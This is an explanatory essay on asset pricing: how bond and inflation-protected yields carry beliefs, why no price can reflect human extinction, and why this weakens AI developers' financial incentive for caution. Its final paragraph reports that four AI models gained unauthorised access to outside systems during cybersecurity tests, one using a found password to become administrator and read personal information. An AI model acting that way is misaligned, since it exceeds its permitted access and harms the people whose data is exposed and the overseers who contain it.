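# Why financial markets cannot price human extinction, and what interest rates reveal about expectations of transformative AI

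## How prices carry beliefs about the future

A bond is a claim on a borrower's future repayments and a share is a claim on a company's future profits, so what investors will pay for either depends on what they expect to happen before the money arrives. Economists therefore treat prices as evidence of what investors believe. For instance, they infer expected inflation from bond prices. Since 2023, several have tried the same method on artificial intelligence, which some researchers expect to speed up economic growth many times over and some fear could kill everyone. An investor who took either prospect seriously would have a reason to save less, which should raise interest rates. Extinction also poses a problem for this method, because no asset pays anyone after it.

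### Bonds, yields and inflation

The simplest bond, known as a zero-coupon bond, makes one payment on a fixed date and nothing before then. Take one that pays $1,000 in ten years. If it sells for $610 today, the buyer's money grows by about 5.07% a year until repayment, and that annual return is the bond's yield. The payment never changes, so price and yield move in opposite directions: should the price drop to $580, the next buyer gets the same $1,000 for less and earns about 5.6% a year. Traders count such changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, and would call this one a rise of 53 basis points. (Most government bonds also pay interest every six months, which complicates the arithmetic and leaves the logic alone.)

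The 5.07% figure was the actual yield on ten-year US government bonds, called Treasuries, at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It is a nominal yield, which means it isn't adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate is the nominal yield minus expected inflation. Measuring it takes some care because investors' expectations of inflation over the next ten years can't be observed directly.

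Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, avoid most of this difficulty. According to TreasuryDirect, the US Treasury's site for bond buyers, the principal, which is the sum the government owes, rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index. The government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal every six months, and when the bond matures it repays the adjusted or the original principal, whichever is greater. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the yield on TIPS is close to a yield in goods. The Treasury has published these real yields daily since January 2004 in its *Interest Rate Statistics*, deriving them from closing market prices. On December 2, 2026, the ten-year real yield was 2.91%.

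At that yield, a stripped-down TIPS promising $1,000 of today's purchasing power in ten years would cost $751. The ordinary bond costs $610. If inflation averages 2.1% a year, goods that cost $1,000 now will cost $1,231 in ten years, the TIPS will pay $1,231, and the two bonds will have the same return. If inflation is higher, the TIPS will return more. So 2.1% is a rough estimate of the inflation that investors expect. It is rough because some buyers pay extra for protection against inflation surprises and because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries.

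The real yield is also the price of consumption now in terms of consumption later. Someone who goes without 100 baskets of groceries today and puts the money into TIPS can buy about 133 baskets in ten years. Anything that changes how much people want consumption now relative to consumption later should move the real yield.

### How much a payment is worth in good times and bad

Few payments are as certain as a Treasury's, so a theory of prices has to deal with uncertainty. Economists do this by listing states of the world, each a complete way the future could turn out. They treat an asset as a list of payments, one for each state. The same payment is normally worth more in states where people are poorer, because their marginal utility, the extra benefit from one more unit of consumption, is higher.

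Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the first chapter of a finance textbook, derives the price of any asset from this one idea. Picture an investor deciding whether to buy slightly more of something. The cost is the consumption given up today, valued at today's marginal utility. The gain is the payoff, valued at marginal utility in whichever state arrives, averaged over the states and marked down a little for impatience. The investor keeps buying as long as the gain exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal. Rearranging that equality gives the pricing rule:

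price = E(m × payoff), where m = β × (marginal utility in the future state ÷ marginal utility today)

E is the expected value, the average over states weighted by their probabilities, and β is the discount for impatience. The stochastic discount factor, m, gives each state a weight equal to the value today of one unit of consumption delivered in that state, before adjusting for the state's probability. This weight is high in states where people are poor.

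To illustrate the rule, suppose consumption is 100 today and next year brings either a boom, in which it rises to 110, or a slump, with both equally likely. Let β be 0.98, and let marginal utility be inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so that someone who consumes twice as much values an extra unit a quarter as much. The weight on the boom is then 0.98 × (100/110)², or 0.810.

| State | Chance | Consumption | Weight (m) | Safe bond pays | Share pays |
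|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50% | 110 | 0.810 | 100 | 120 |
| Slump | 50% | 95 | 1.086 | 100 | 80 |
| **Price today** | | | | **94.8** | **92.0** |

Both assets pay 100 on average, yet the share is cheaper. It pays most in the boom, when an extra unit matters least to investors, so they will hold it only if the low price gives them a higher expected return (8.7%, against 5.5% on the bond). If the share instead paid 80 in the boom and 120 in the slump, its price would rise to 97.5, above that of the safe bond. Insurance is an asset of this type, and Cochrane observes that people gladly pay more for it than they expect to get back because it pays out after a loss, such as a house fire.

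The rule itself assumes very little. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond yields around the release dates of AI models, point out that some set of weights will fit all traded prices as long as the market offers no free profits. Where the weights come from is much less settled. The example derives them from consumption, an assumption under which the theory explains share returns poorly. Cochrane reports that over fifty postwar years US shares returned about 9% a year after inflation and short-term Treasury bills about 1%, while consumption barely fluctuated. To explain this gap, marginal utility would have to fall with roughly the fiftieth power of consumption, where the example uses the second. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. Cochrane suggests that people may fear risk far more than anyone thought, that shareholders may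 have been lucky, or that something may be badly wrong with the model. Any argument that predicts prices from AI's effect on consumption has the same problem.

### Why a safe bond is easier to interpret than a share

A safe bond pays the same amount in every state, so its price depends on the weights alone. In the table, 94.8 is simply the average weight, 0.948, times 100. Andrews and Farboodi write the general version as a formula for the yield on a bond that pays one unit in h years:

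yield = E(M)^(−1/h) − 1

Here M is the weight on consumption h years ahead. The TIPS that costs $751 for every $1,000 of purchasing power therefore gives an average weight of 0.751 on consumption ten years from now. If its yield falls, the average weight has gone up. (This assumes that investors fully trust the government to pay.)

A share's price depends on two unknowns, the weights and the profits, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose investors learn that a boom would raise consumption to 120 instead of 110. The weight on the boom drops from 0.810 to 0.681, and the safe bond falls from 94.8 to 88.3. If the same news also raises the share's payoff in the boom from 120 to 143, the share costs 92.1, almost the same as before. Someone watching only the share price would miss that investors had changed their expectations for both the economy and the company.

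Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 essay that interest rates should reveal what investors expect of AI. They think shares are close to useless for this purpose, because advanced AI might raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, with no obvious net effect on the price. They also worry that governments might seize the profits of any company that built such a system, that the company might not be listed on a stock exchange (OpenAI was not at the time), and that shares would be worth nothing if the AI killed everyone.

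One reader of the essay objected that investors' expectations about AI are better judged by the price of semiconductor shares relative to other shares. Chip makers are mostly listed companies, are hard for new rivals to displace, and should do better than the average firm if investors come to expect an AI boom. The reader noted that shares in the chip designer Nvidia had risen about 161% in under a year. This is a fair reply to the point about discounting, because a higher interest rate lowers both prices and its effect on the comparison partly cancels. But the relative price mostly reflects which companies investors expect to profit, and chip makers could sell a great many chips without much change in the growth of the wider economy.

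### Efficient markets and what they ask of traders

A belief gets into a price only if somebody trades on it. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) gave the standard definition of an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that real markets come close to this. In an essay for Chicago Booth, Cochrane attributes efficiency to competition. Traders who see a sign that an asset is too cheap buy it, which pushes up the price until it reflects the news.

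A market can be efficient in this sense and still crash, provided nobody could have predicted the crash. The hypothesis implies that professional fund managers should do no better than people who simply hold the whole market, and Cochrane says studies have mostly supported this, to the surprise of many. The hypothesis fails in some cases. Share prices often jump when a company's inside information comes out, which means they had not fully reflected it before.

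In *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Fama (1991) acknowledged that the literal version of the hypothesis is certainly false, since it would require information and trading to cost nothing. He thought it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. Knowledge therefore reaches the price only if somebody can profit from it. That person has to acquire the knowledge, have money to stake on it, hold the position until events or other traders prove it right, and then collect.

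*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines the traders who are supposed to correct wrong prices. Textbooks assume that these traders need no capital and take no risk, but in practice they do both, and they are a fairly small group of specialists who invest other people's money. They may fail to correct prices just when prices are most wrong. A bet on something that may happen in ten or thirty years, as many bets on AI would be, looks especially hard to sustain under these conditions.

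Fama also identified the joint-hypothesis problem, which affects every attempt to read beliefs from prices. Testing whether a price reflects information properly requires a model of what the proper price would be, so any test of efficiency also tests that model. If the price and the model disagree, the market or the model may be wrong. Fama doubted that anyone would ever fully solve this problem. He thought the event study, which compares price changes around chosen dates with price changes on other dates, came nearest to escaping it. Andrews and Farboodi use that method for AI.

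### Transformative AI and its two extreme cases

The term transformative AI comes from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the human trajectory at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of their essay, divides it into two cases that economists can model: aligned transformative AI, which makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

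At 30% annual growth, the world economy doubles in less than three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten. At 3%, which is closer to the pace of recent decades, it grows by about a third in ten years. Chow and colleagues took the 30% threshold from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls growth of at least that rate explosive because it would be about ten times the usual rate, much as the industrial revolution raised growth about tenfold. They describe the numbers as rough approximations.

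These definitions differ from ordinary usage. "Aligned" usually describes an AI system that pursues the goals its makers intended, whatever its effect on growth. Here, such a system would not count as aligned transformative AI if it raised growth only to 8%, and a system that took power from humanity but left people alive would not count as unaligned. The second exclusion matters when reading opinion surveys. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher who answered gave a 10% chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That figure includes outcomes in which people might still own bonds and care what they pay.

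Many forecasts fall between the two cases. When the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists in 2023 how AI would affect world growth over the next decade, 64% chose the answer that growth would rise to between 4% and 6%, though many of them added that they expected less. The other 36% expected no change. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an AI that automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers immediate extinction, but also an AI takeover that ends in extinction only some years later, with people still consuming in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi set no threshold and define transformative AI as any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through consumption or through the risk to human survival. The two extremes are still the natural place to begin because they give the sharpest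 predictions about interest rates, but investors who put little weight on either could still expect a great deal from AI.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Fama's joint-hypothesis problem adds a third possibility, that the model connecting AI with interest rates is wrong. Choosing among the three requires knowing whether any price can reflect the chance of human extinction, when nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet, and whether current prices reflect an expectation of transformative AI, good or bad.

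## Why no asset pays out after extinction

Each possible state of the world normally has a positive weight in asset prices, because someone in that state would value a little more consumption. After human extinction, nobody would be left to use a payment, so the weight on that state is zero and it adds nothing to any price, whether its probability is one in a million or one in two.

The economist Robin Hanson mentioned in passing in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that speculative markets wouldn't price in extinction, since it destroys all assets and all investors. The loss of the investors alone is enough to prevent pricing. Gold bars would survive many kinds of extinction, but a claim on them afterward would still be worthless today because no one would be left to collect.

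Textbook finance usually rules out a weight of zero. If a state had one, an investor could get a payment in that state for nothing, and a working market shouldn't offer that kind of free profit. Andrews and Farboodi relax this rule for extinction. They explicitly assume that human investors don't value payouts that arrive after human extinction, so an asset that pays only then costs nothing but doesn't offer anyone a free profit.

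### How the probability cancels

Let p be the probability that extinction comes before an asset's payment date. Splitting the pricing rule into survival and extinction gives:

price = (1 − p) × E(m × payoff, given survival) + p × 0

If investors put the probability of extinction before a given date at p, the price of every asset that pays on that date includes the same factor, 1 − p. Dividing one such price by another cancels this factor, so the ratio depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

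In the earlier example, the safe bond costs 94.8 and the share costs 92.0, and both pay out in a year. We assume that boom and slump stay equally likely as long as people survive.

| Chance of extinction within the year | Safe bond | Share | Share ÷ bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8 | 92.0 | 0.971 |
| 1% | 93.8 | 91.1 | 0.971 |
| 20% | 75.8 | 73.6 | 0.971 |

When the probability of extinction, p, is 20%, both assets have lost a fifth of their value, and the share still costs 97.1% of what the bond costs. An investor who becomes convinced of the danger therefore has no reason to swap one for the other. Only spending the money now has become more attractive, which is why p can still affect the interest rate.

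When assets are compared, their payment dates have to match. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a payment due next year loses 1% of its value and a payment due in thirty years loses 26%, so a long bond gets cheaper relative to a short one. This shift in relative prices is a change in interest rates. A share, which pays dividends for decades, should therefore be compared with bonds that pay over a similar period.

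A second condition is that news of a higher extinction risk does not also change what people expect if they survive, because that would move price ratios. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), whose body AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models, for example, a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but leaves the typical investor a quarter poorer. Shares in AI companies do well in that event, so investors pay more for them as partial insurance. If some of these leaps end in extinction, the extra price shrinks, because nobody would be alive to collect the insurance in those cases.

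Extinction risk affects the price of AI shares relative to other shares only by changing the chance of a leap in AI given survival. Suppose the chance of a leap is 2% and half of all leaps are fatal. Given survival, the chance of a leap is then 1.01%. From the relative price alone, an investor couldn't tell this from a world with a 1.01% chance of a leap and no danger of extinction.

### Insurance and bets

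Insurance and derivatives cannot price human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Consider a policy that pays $1 million if humanity goes extinct within a year. The buyer would pay nothing for it because they could never spend the money, and the seller would accept any premium because they would never have to pay a claim. A derivative with the same payoff fails for the same reason.

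People use prediction markets to estimate probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if some event happens, and traders read its price, after a small correction for interest, as the chance of the event. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by next year is worth nothing, because nobody would be left to spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays whenever anyone is alive to spend it, so it will sell for the same price as a safe bond. Anyone who turned these prices into odds would conclude that extinction was impossible, even if every trader put the chance at 20%, and adding more traders or better-informed ones wouldn't change that.

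The essay *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* disputes that dead bettors are the main difficulty. It points out that people might survive many of the disasters that go under the name of existential risk, and that others, such as a nuclear winter, would take time to finish everyone off. Markets would probably collapse after such an event, but not certainly. The flaw that the essay considers fatal is that a rational bettor on disaster makes money only if the disaster actually happens. This is a fair point about existential risk in the broad sense, and it leaves the argument about extinction alone. (Some people have bet on extinction by having the sceptic pay in advance, an arrangement with problems of its own.)

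Professional investors have had a version of this argument about nuclear war. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the investment strategist Peter Berezin put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%, but still advised clients to stay bullish on shares. Berezin reasoned that no portfolio can hedge against the end of civilisation, so investors should largely ignore the risk and own what will do well if it doesn't happen. *Pricing existential risk* (Oman Observer, 2022) replied that the risk can't be hedged but does matter, because it makes a future with no profits more likely and so lowers the fair value of every share. The risk also lowers the fair value of government debt.

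I think both views are partly right. Under the formula, a 10% risk of extinction takes 10% off the fair value of both bonds and shares, so, as Berezin held, it gives no reason to prefer bonds to shares. If investors have underestimated the risk, both are overpriced, and their prices could fall before any war if investors raised their estimates.

### Extinction is not an extreme kind of crash

Extinction may seem to be the worst case of the catastrophes that economists have studied in financial markets for decades. *The Equity Risk Premium* (Rietz, 1988) added unlikely but severe market crashes to a standard model and found that they could explain both the high returns on shares and the low returns on safe assets. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) then checked whether such crashes happen often enough to explain those returns. It counted 60 episodes across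 35 countries in which output per person fell by between 15% and 64%, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. That is a chance of about 1.7% per country per year.

These disasters leave survivors who are poor, so the weight on such a state is high. Suppose the example includes a 1% chance that consumption halves, from 100 to 50, and that in this state the bond still pays 100 while the share pays only 20. The weight on the state is 0.98 × (100/50)², or 3.92, roughly four times the weight on the slump. The bond's price rises from 94.8 to 97.8 and the share's falls from 92.0 to 91.9, so the share now costs 94.0% as much as the bond. By contrast, a 1% chance of extinction lowered both prices and left their ratio unchanged.

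(The share needn't fall in absolute terms. In Barro's main model dividends drop only as much as consumption does, and fear of disaster makes people want to hold more of everything. Shares get dearer as well, though by less than safe bonds.)

An earlier version of the work, Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, puts both kinds of catastrophe into one model. In the first, output collapses but property rights hold and life goes on. The second is the end of the world, for which the examples are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision. Write d for the yearly chance of the survivable disaster, b for the fraction of output it destroys, θ for the power at which marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and σ for the size of ordinary yearly fluctuations. The equity premium, which is the extra return on shares over safe assets, is then approximately:

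premium = θσ² + d × b × [(1 − b)^(−θ) − 1]

With θ at 3 and ordinary fluctuations of 2% a year, the first term is about a tenth of a percentage point, while the actual premium in the large rich economies has averaged about seven points. A disaster that halves output makes marginal utility eight times as high, an increase of seven times its normal level. A share loses half its payoff in that disaster, while the bond loses nothing. Multiplying the increase of seven by the loss of one half gives 3.5, so each percentage point of disaster risk adds about 3.5 points to the premium. In Barro's full calculation, a 1% yearly risk raises the premium from 0.1 to 3.4 points and lowers the safe rate from 9.3% to 2.6%.

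The probability of human extinction doesn't appear in the formula for the equity premium, which is the extra return on shares over safe bonds. Extinction would affect both equally, so its probability can't explain why shares return more, and a high premium is not evidence that investors fear extinction.

If consumption falls to 10 instead of 50, the weight in the example rises to 98, and if it falls to 1, the weight is 9,800. The weight is still enormous if one person survives, but it drops to zero if no one does. A model that represents extinction as zero consumption and applies the usual formula will therefore give infinite weight to a state that should have none. In the preface, the part of the paper that a human wrote, Chen lists this among the AI agents' minor errors and says that consumption after extinction is better left undefined.

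Even in a survivable disaster, government debt is not always safe. Barro reports that in four countries during the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 18% a year after inflation while short-term government bills gained 8%. In the First World War, inflation caused French bills to lose 9.3% a year, while French shares lost 5.7%. So fear of war may raise the price of government debt less than fear of depression would.

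Hanson looked for a hint about the risk of extinction in the price of survivable disasters. He used estimates by the economists Pindyck and Wang, based on US data, of what investors seem to believe about sudden losses of capital. Extended to two centuries, their formula gives a chance of 1.6 in 100,000 that a shock destroys more than half of all capital. Even with a much more pessimistic estimate of how often big shocks occur, a loss of 95% has a chance of one in a million. Hanson asked how likely extinction could be if there's almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. The implied inference, that extinction is very unlikely, is reasonable for wars and plagues, which come in all sizes. It is much weaker for a cause that might kill everyone or hardly anyone, and Hanson added that the fitted curve would miss any way in which very large disasters differ from small ones.

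### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery in a televised speech on the evening of 22 October, and nuclear war seemed possible at any moment until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed six days later to withdraw the missiles. Share prices seem to have reacted little. The US market fell 2.63% the day after the speech, less than half of its 6.95% fall on 28 May that year, when there was no nuclear crisis.

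Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, looked for an effect of the Cuban Missile Crisis on daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Using data for 1962 alone, they found a statistical break in US returns on 23 October. But Canadian shares had eleven days in the study period that were worse than any at the height of the crisis, and Mexican shares rose on the 23rd. The clearest effect appeared only when they isolated the worst 1% of daily returns. Among those returns, higher uncertainty, measured by how extreme recent US returns had been, went with markedly larger losses in all three countries. They suggest several reasons for the weak response, including that tensions over Cuba had been building for months. They also note that investors had no obvious hedge, since a nuclear war that made a bet on a market collapse pay off would probably also have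 killed the bettor.

Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, sorted 601 companies by the location of their headquarters, because government experts and the public both expected the Soviet Union to aim at big cities. On 23 October, shares in companies based in the ten largest metropolitan areas fell by 0.73 percentage points more than the rest, after allowing for industry and other known influences on returns. The gap was wider among large companies, at 0.99 points, and it shrank as the crisis ended. When Finer reassigned companies to cities at random a thousand times, a gap of that size almost never appeared.

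This is good evidence that investors thought about nuclear war, but it can't show that they feared extinction. Companies in New York and in a small town are equally worthless when nobody is alive, so their relative price can move only if investors picture a war after which one of them still has an office and customers. Surveys from the time suggest that many did. Most Americans put their own odds of surviving a nuclear war at no better than even, yet in 1963 a majority thought that the country could recover from one. Commodity prices are consistent with this. Time reported that gold reached its highest London price of the year and that speculators bid up sugar, grain and copper futures because they expected shortages, which can occur only if people are alive to need the goods.

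Treasury bills provide a rough test of whether investors feared imminent extinction. If investors had suddenly seen a 1% chance that everyone would be dead within four weeks, a four-week bill should have lost 1% of its value, raising its annual yield by about 13 percentage points. In Finer's data the yield fell by half a basis point. A rush for safe assets could have hidden part of the effect, but hardly all of it, so investors probably gave little thought to immediate extinction.

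The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) observed that US shares were flat over the thirteen days of the crisis and suggested that the history books may have exaggerated the danger. A post on Econlib (2017) argued instead that a small market reaction to a risk of apocalypse shouldn't reassure anyone, because even a small increase in such a risk is terrible. The second argument fits the arithmetic better, since a 1% chance of losing everything justifies a fall of about 1%, which is an ordinary bad day on the stock market.

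The reaction may still have been too small for the risk that investors perceived. Finer estimated from opinion polls and the number of past crises that people gave a typical nuclear crisis about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. In the model, that estimate is consistent with a 2.63% fall only if investors mind risk much less than economists normally assume (a θ of between 1.4 and 2.0, where other studies of disasters use 3 to 6). Finer leaves open whether investors underreacted, whether they really minded risk that little, or whether polls of the public misrepresent the people who set prices. One suggestion is that professional fund managers had little reason to guard against a war, because they would lose clients if it never came and might not survive to get the credit if it did.

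### Cases that strain the premises

The argument holds only if everyone dies, and many of the catastrophes people worry about would leave survivors. If a few thousand people lived on in shelters, a payout would be extremely valuable to them because they would be desperately poor. But most financial claims would be worthless to them, since a bond needs a government to repay it and a share needs a company. Hanson has suggested trading tickets for a place in a refuge, which survivors could use. Ticket prices would rise with the fear of any disaster the refuge could withstand, but they would not reflect the risk of one that also killed the people inside.

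Loss of human control over AI is harder to classify, because people might remain alive while machines, or whoever commanded them, took everything they owned. Barro's model treats a general loss of property rights as equivalent to the end of the world for pricing assets, and for bonds and shares this seems right. Extinction makes the weight on a payment zero, whereas expropriation may make the weight very high but reduces the payment itself to zero, so the product is zero in both cases. The two cases differ for any asset the new owners fail to take. Barro mentions that gold, diamonds and Swiss bank accounts do better than shares or government bills in a major war, and such assets should rise relative to bonds if investors come to fear expropriation. Investors can also be slow to see it coming. Burdekin and Siklos cite research finding that the main share indices in France and Poland fell by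 less than 25% from their earlier peaks, even though both countries faced the end of their existence as independent states early in the Second World War.

People also save for their children, so a bond that pays out after an investor's death still has value to the investor. In Finer's model, such a payment is worth some fraction, between zero and one, of its value to a living investor. In one version of the model, the fraction that best fitted 1962 prices was close to one. Extinction would kill the heirs too. Someone might still care about what comes afterwards, such as wildlife or AI systems that outlived their makers. But to affect prices, that person would need an asset that kept paying and a way to get the money to those beneficiaries with no court or bank left to carry out the instructions.

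A slow extinction with plenty of warning would allow more trade. If people knew they had five years left, a bond due in two would still be worth having, but a bond due in ten would not. Someone who had bet against long bonds before the news came out could collect the winnings and spend them in the time left. But the profit would come from other traders changing their minds, not from the extinction itself. Two payments due on the same date would keep the same relative price throughout.

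Andrews and Farboodi point out that an extra payment would also be worthless if AI created a world in which everyone could consume without limit, so that state would have zero weight too. Explosive growth comes close to this. In the running example, a unit of consumption after ten years of 30% growth has about a hundredth of the weight it would have after ten years of 3% growth. Shares could still matter in such a boom if company profits grew a hundredfold. With unlimited plenty, no profit is large enough, and the chance of utopia cancels from price ratios just as the chance of extinction does. When Andrews and Farboodi compare the prices of different Treasury bonds around AI releases, they can therefore test for changes in other beliefs, but they can't distinguish hope of utopia from fear of extinction.

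## What the missing price does to the reward for caution

When an AI company spends longer on safety tests, its shareholders give up profit. If the tests prevent human extinction, the shareholders' only financial gain is the value their shares would otherwise have lost. Because no asset pays anyone after extinction, the share price can reflect the danger only through this possible loss. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to favour caution, but it is much weaker than the reason their own survival gives them.

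### A cautious plan and a fast one

Suppose an AI company can choose between two plans. The cautious plan makes the company worth 100 if humanity survives and adds no extinction risk. The fast plan makes it worth 120 if humanity survives but adds an extinction risk of p. The company's market value under the fast plan is (1 − p) × 120, which stays above 100 until p reaches 1 − 100/120, or 16.7%. At a 10% risk of killing everyone, the company is worth 108, so the fast plan makes its shareholders 8% richer than the cautious plan would.

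A 10% risk of extinction lowers the share price only as much as a 10% risk that this one company goes bankrupt. In general, a plan that adds an extinction risk of p has to raise profits by p/(1 − p) to keep the share price from falling, which is about 1% for a 1% risk and 33% for a 25% risk.

Some people who build AI put the danger in this range. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gives a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, though his own words in an interview were broader and covered anything going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

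These estimates are for the risk from AI as a whole, while p is only the risk that one company's haste adds. If that were a tenth of a 25% risk, p would be 2.5%, and a 2.6% gain in profits would offset it. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) considered disappointing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For a company growing that fast, a lead of a few months could easily raise profits by more than 2.6%.

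The case for caution is even weaker if a rival would impose the same risk anyway. The cautious plan is then worth (1 − p) × 100 and the fast plan (1 − p) × 120, so the fast plan is worth 20% more at any p below 100%. Even shareholders who put the chance of extinction at 90% would prefer the fast plan, which would be worth 12 compared with 10 for the cautious one. If there is only a 50% chance that the rival would impose the risk, the fast plan is worth more when p is below 28.6%. These results hold only if the company's risk replaces the rival's. If each project could kill everyone independently of the other, holding back would still remove one of the two dangers, and the threshold would return to 16.7%.

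Elon Musk gave a version of this reasoning in June 2025, when he said that advanced AI was "happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark but treats such incentives as only part of the explanation, giving more weight to engineers who have grown used to extreme risks, ordinary optimism, and executives who talk about extinction without really believing in it. If that is right, companies would hurry somewhat even if share prices gave them no reason to.

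### The loss to everyone else's assets

The company's share price leaves out most of the financial damage. Suppose the company makes up 1% of the market, so all other assets are worth 9,900, and the fast plan does not raise their profits.

| Plan | This company | All other assets | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Fast, 0.1% added risk | 119.9 | 9,890 | 10,010 |
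| Fast, 1% added risk | 118.8 | 9,801 | 9,920 |
| Fast, 10% added risk | 108 | 8,910 | 9,018 |

An investor who owns only this company does better with the fast plan at any risk up to 16.7%. That threshold falls to about 0.2% for someone who owns a share of the whole market, as many pension savers do through index funds. If the fast plan also raised other businesses' profits by 1%, the whole-market threshold would rise only to about 1.2%.

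So the added risk does lower prices slightly across the whole market. But a 1% fall across the market has many possible causes, and it barely shows in the share price that the company's managers watch. The investors who bear the loss may also have little power to change what the company does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, gives a body set up by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects most of the board.

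That arrangement can also protect caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore choose the cautious plan even if the fast one had a higher market value. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for this reason. In the example, buyers who expected the board to be cautious would pay 100 for the company instead of the 108 it could have been worth under the fast plan.

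Even the whole-market figure includes only financial losses. Suppose someone with $100,000 in shares would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. A 1% risk of extinction lowers the expected value of their shares by $1,000. At the same rate, avoiding that 1% chance of dying would be worth about $50,000 to them, and no asset price includes that amount.

Economists use such valuations to estimate how much society should spend on prevention. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones's calculations on AI. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main version, where people care only about themselves, the figure is above 8%. Leigh adds that people not yet born have the most to lose but can't buy insurance, sue for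 damages or pay anyone to protect them.

### Harms that leave someone to sue

Markets can still reward caution, because most AI failures leave customers, courts and regulators in place, and investors lose money when these groups react. In April 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery from xAI. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board" and that SpaceX might therefore face greater regulatory risk. An investor who agreed with Hedley would pay less for SpaceX shares, which would give the company a reason to improve xAI's safety practices.

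The excuse that a rival would do the same anyway is also weaker when the harm is survivable, because courts can hold the rival responsible. Suppose whoever follows the fast plan has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a survivable disaster bankrupts the company at fault.

| What the disaster is | Value if this company goes fast | Value if it is cautious and a rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 96 | 80 |
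| An accident that only the company at fault pays for | 96 | 100 |
| An accident that also halves the value of blameless companies | 96 | 90 |

A cautious company benefits in the second row because it survives its rival's mistake and might even gain the rival's customers. The third row is also a real possibility. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business too. A more indiscriminate backlash would reduce what a company gains from caution.

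Financial incentives for caution also weaken well before a disaster is large enough to kill everyone, because the penalty stops growing once the damage bankrupts the company. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so an accident that does ten times as much damage as the company could pay for costs them the same as one that just bankrupts it. Insurers could in principle charge for the excess, but Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

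Customers sometimes punish restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence department named it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or avoid the company. The refusal wasn't mainly about extinction, but the dispute shows that a powerful customer can penalise a company for keeping a safeguard as well as for lacking one.

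Lawsuits and lost sales do the most to reduce extinction risk when dangerous behaviour first appears on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One found a password, used it to become an administrator and accessed somebody's personal information. Better containment would reduce the company's legal exposure now and might later help contain a much more dangerous model.

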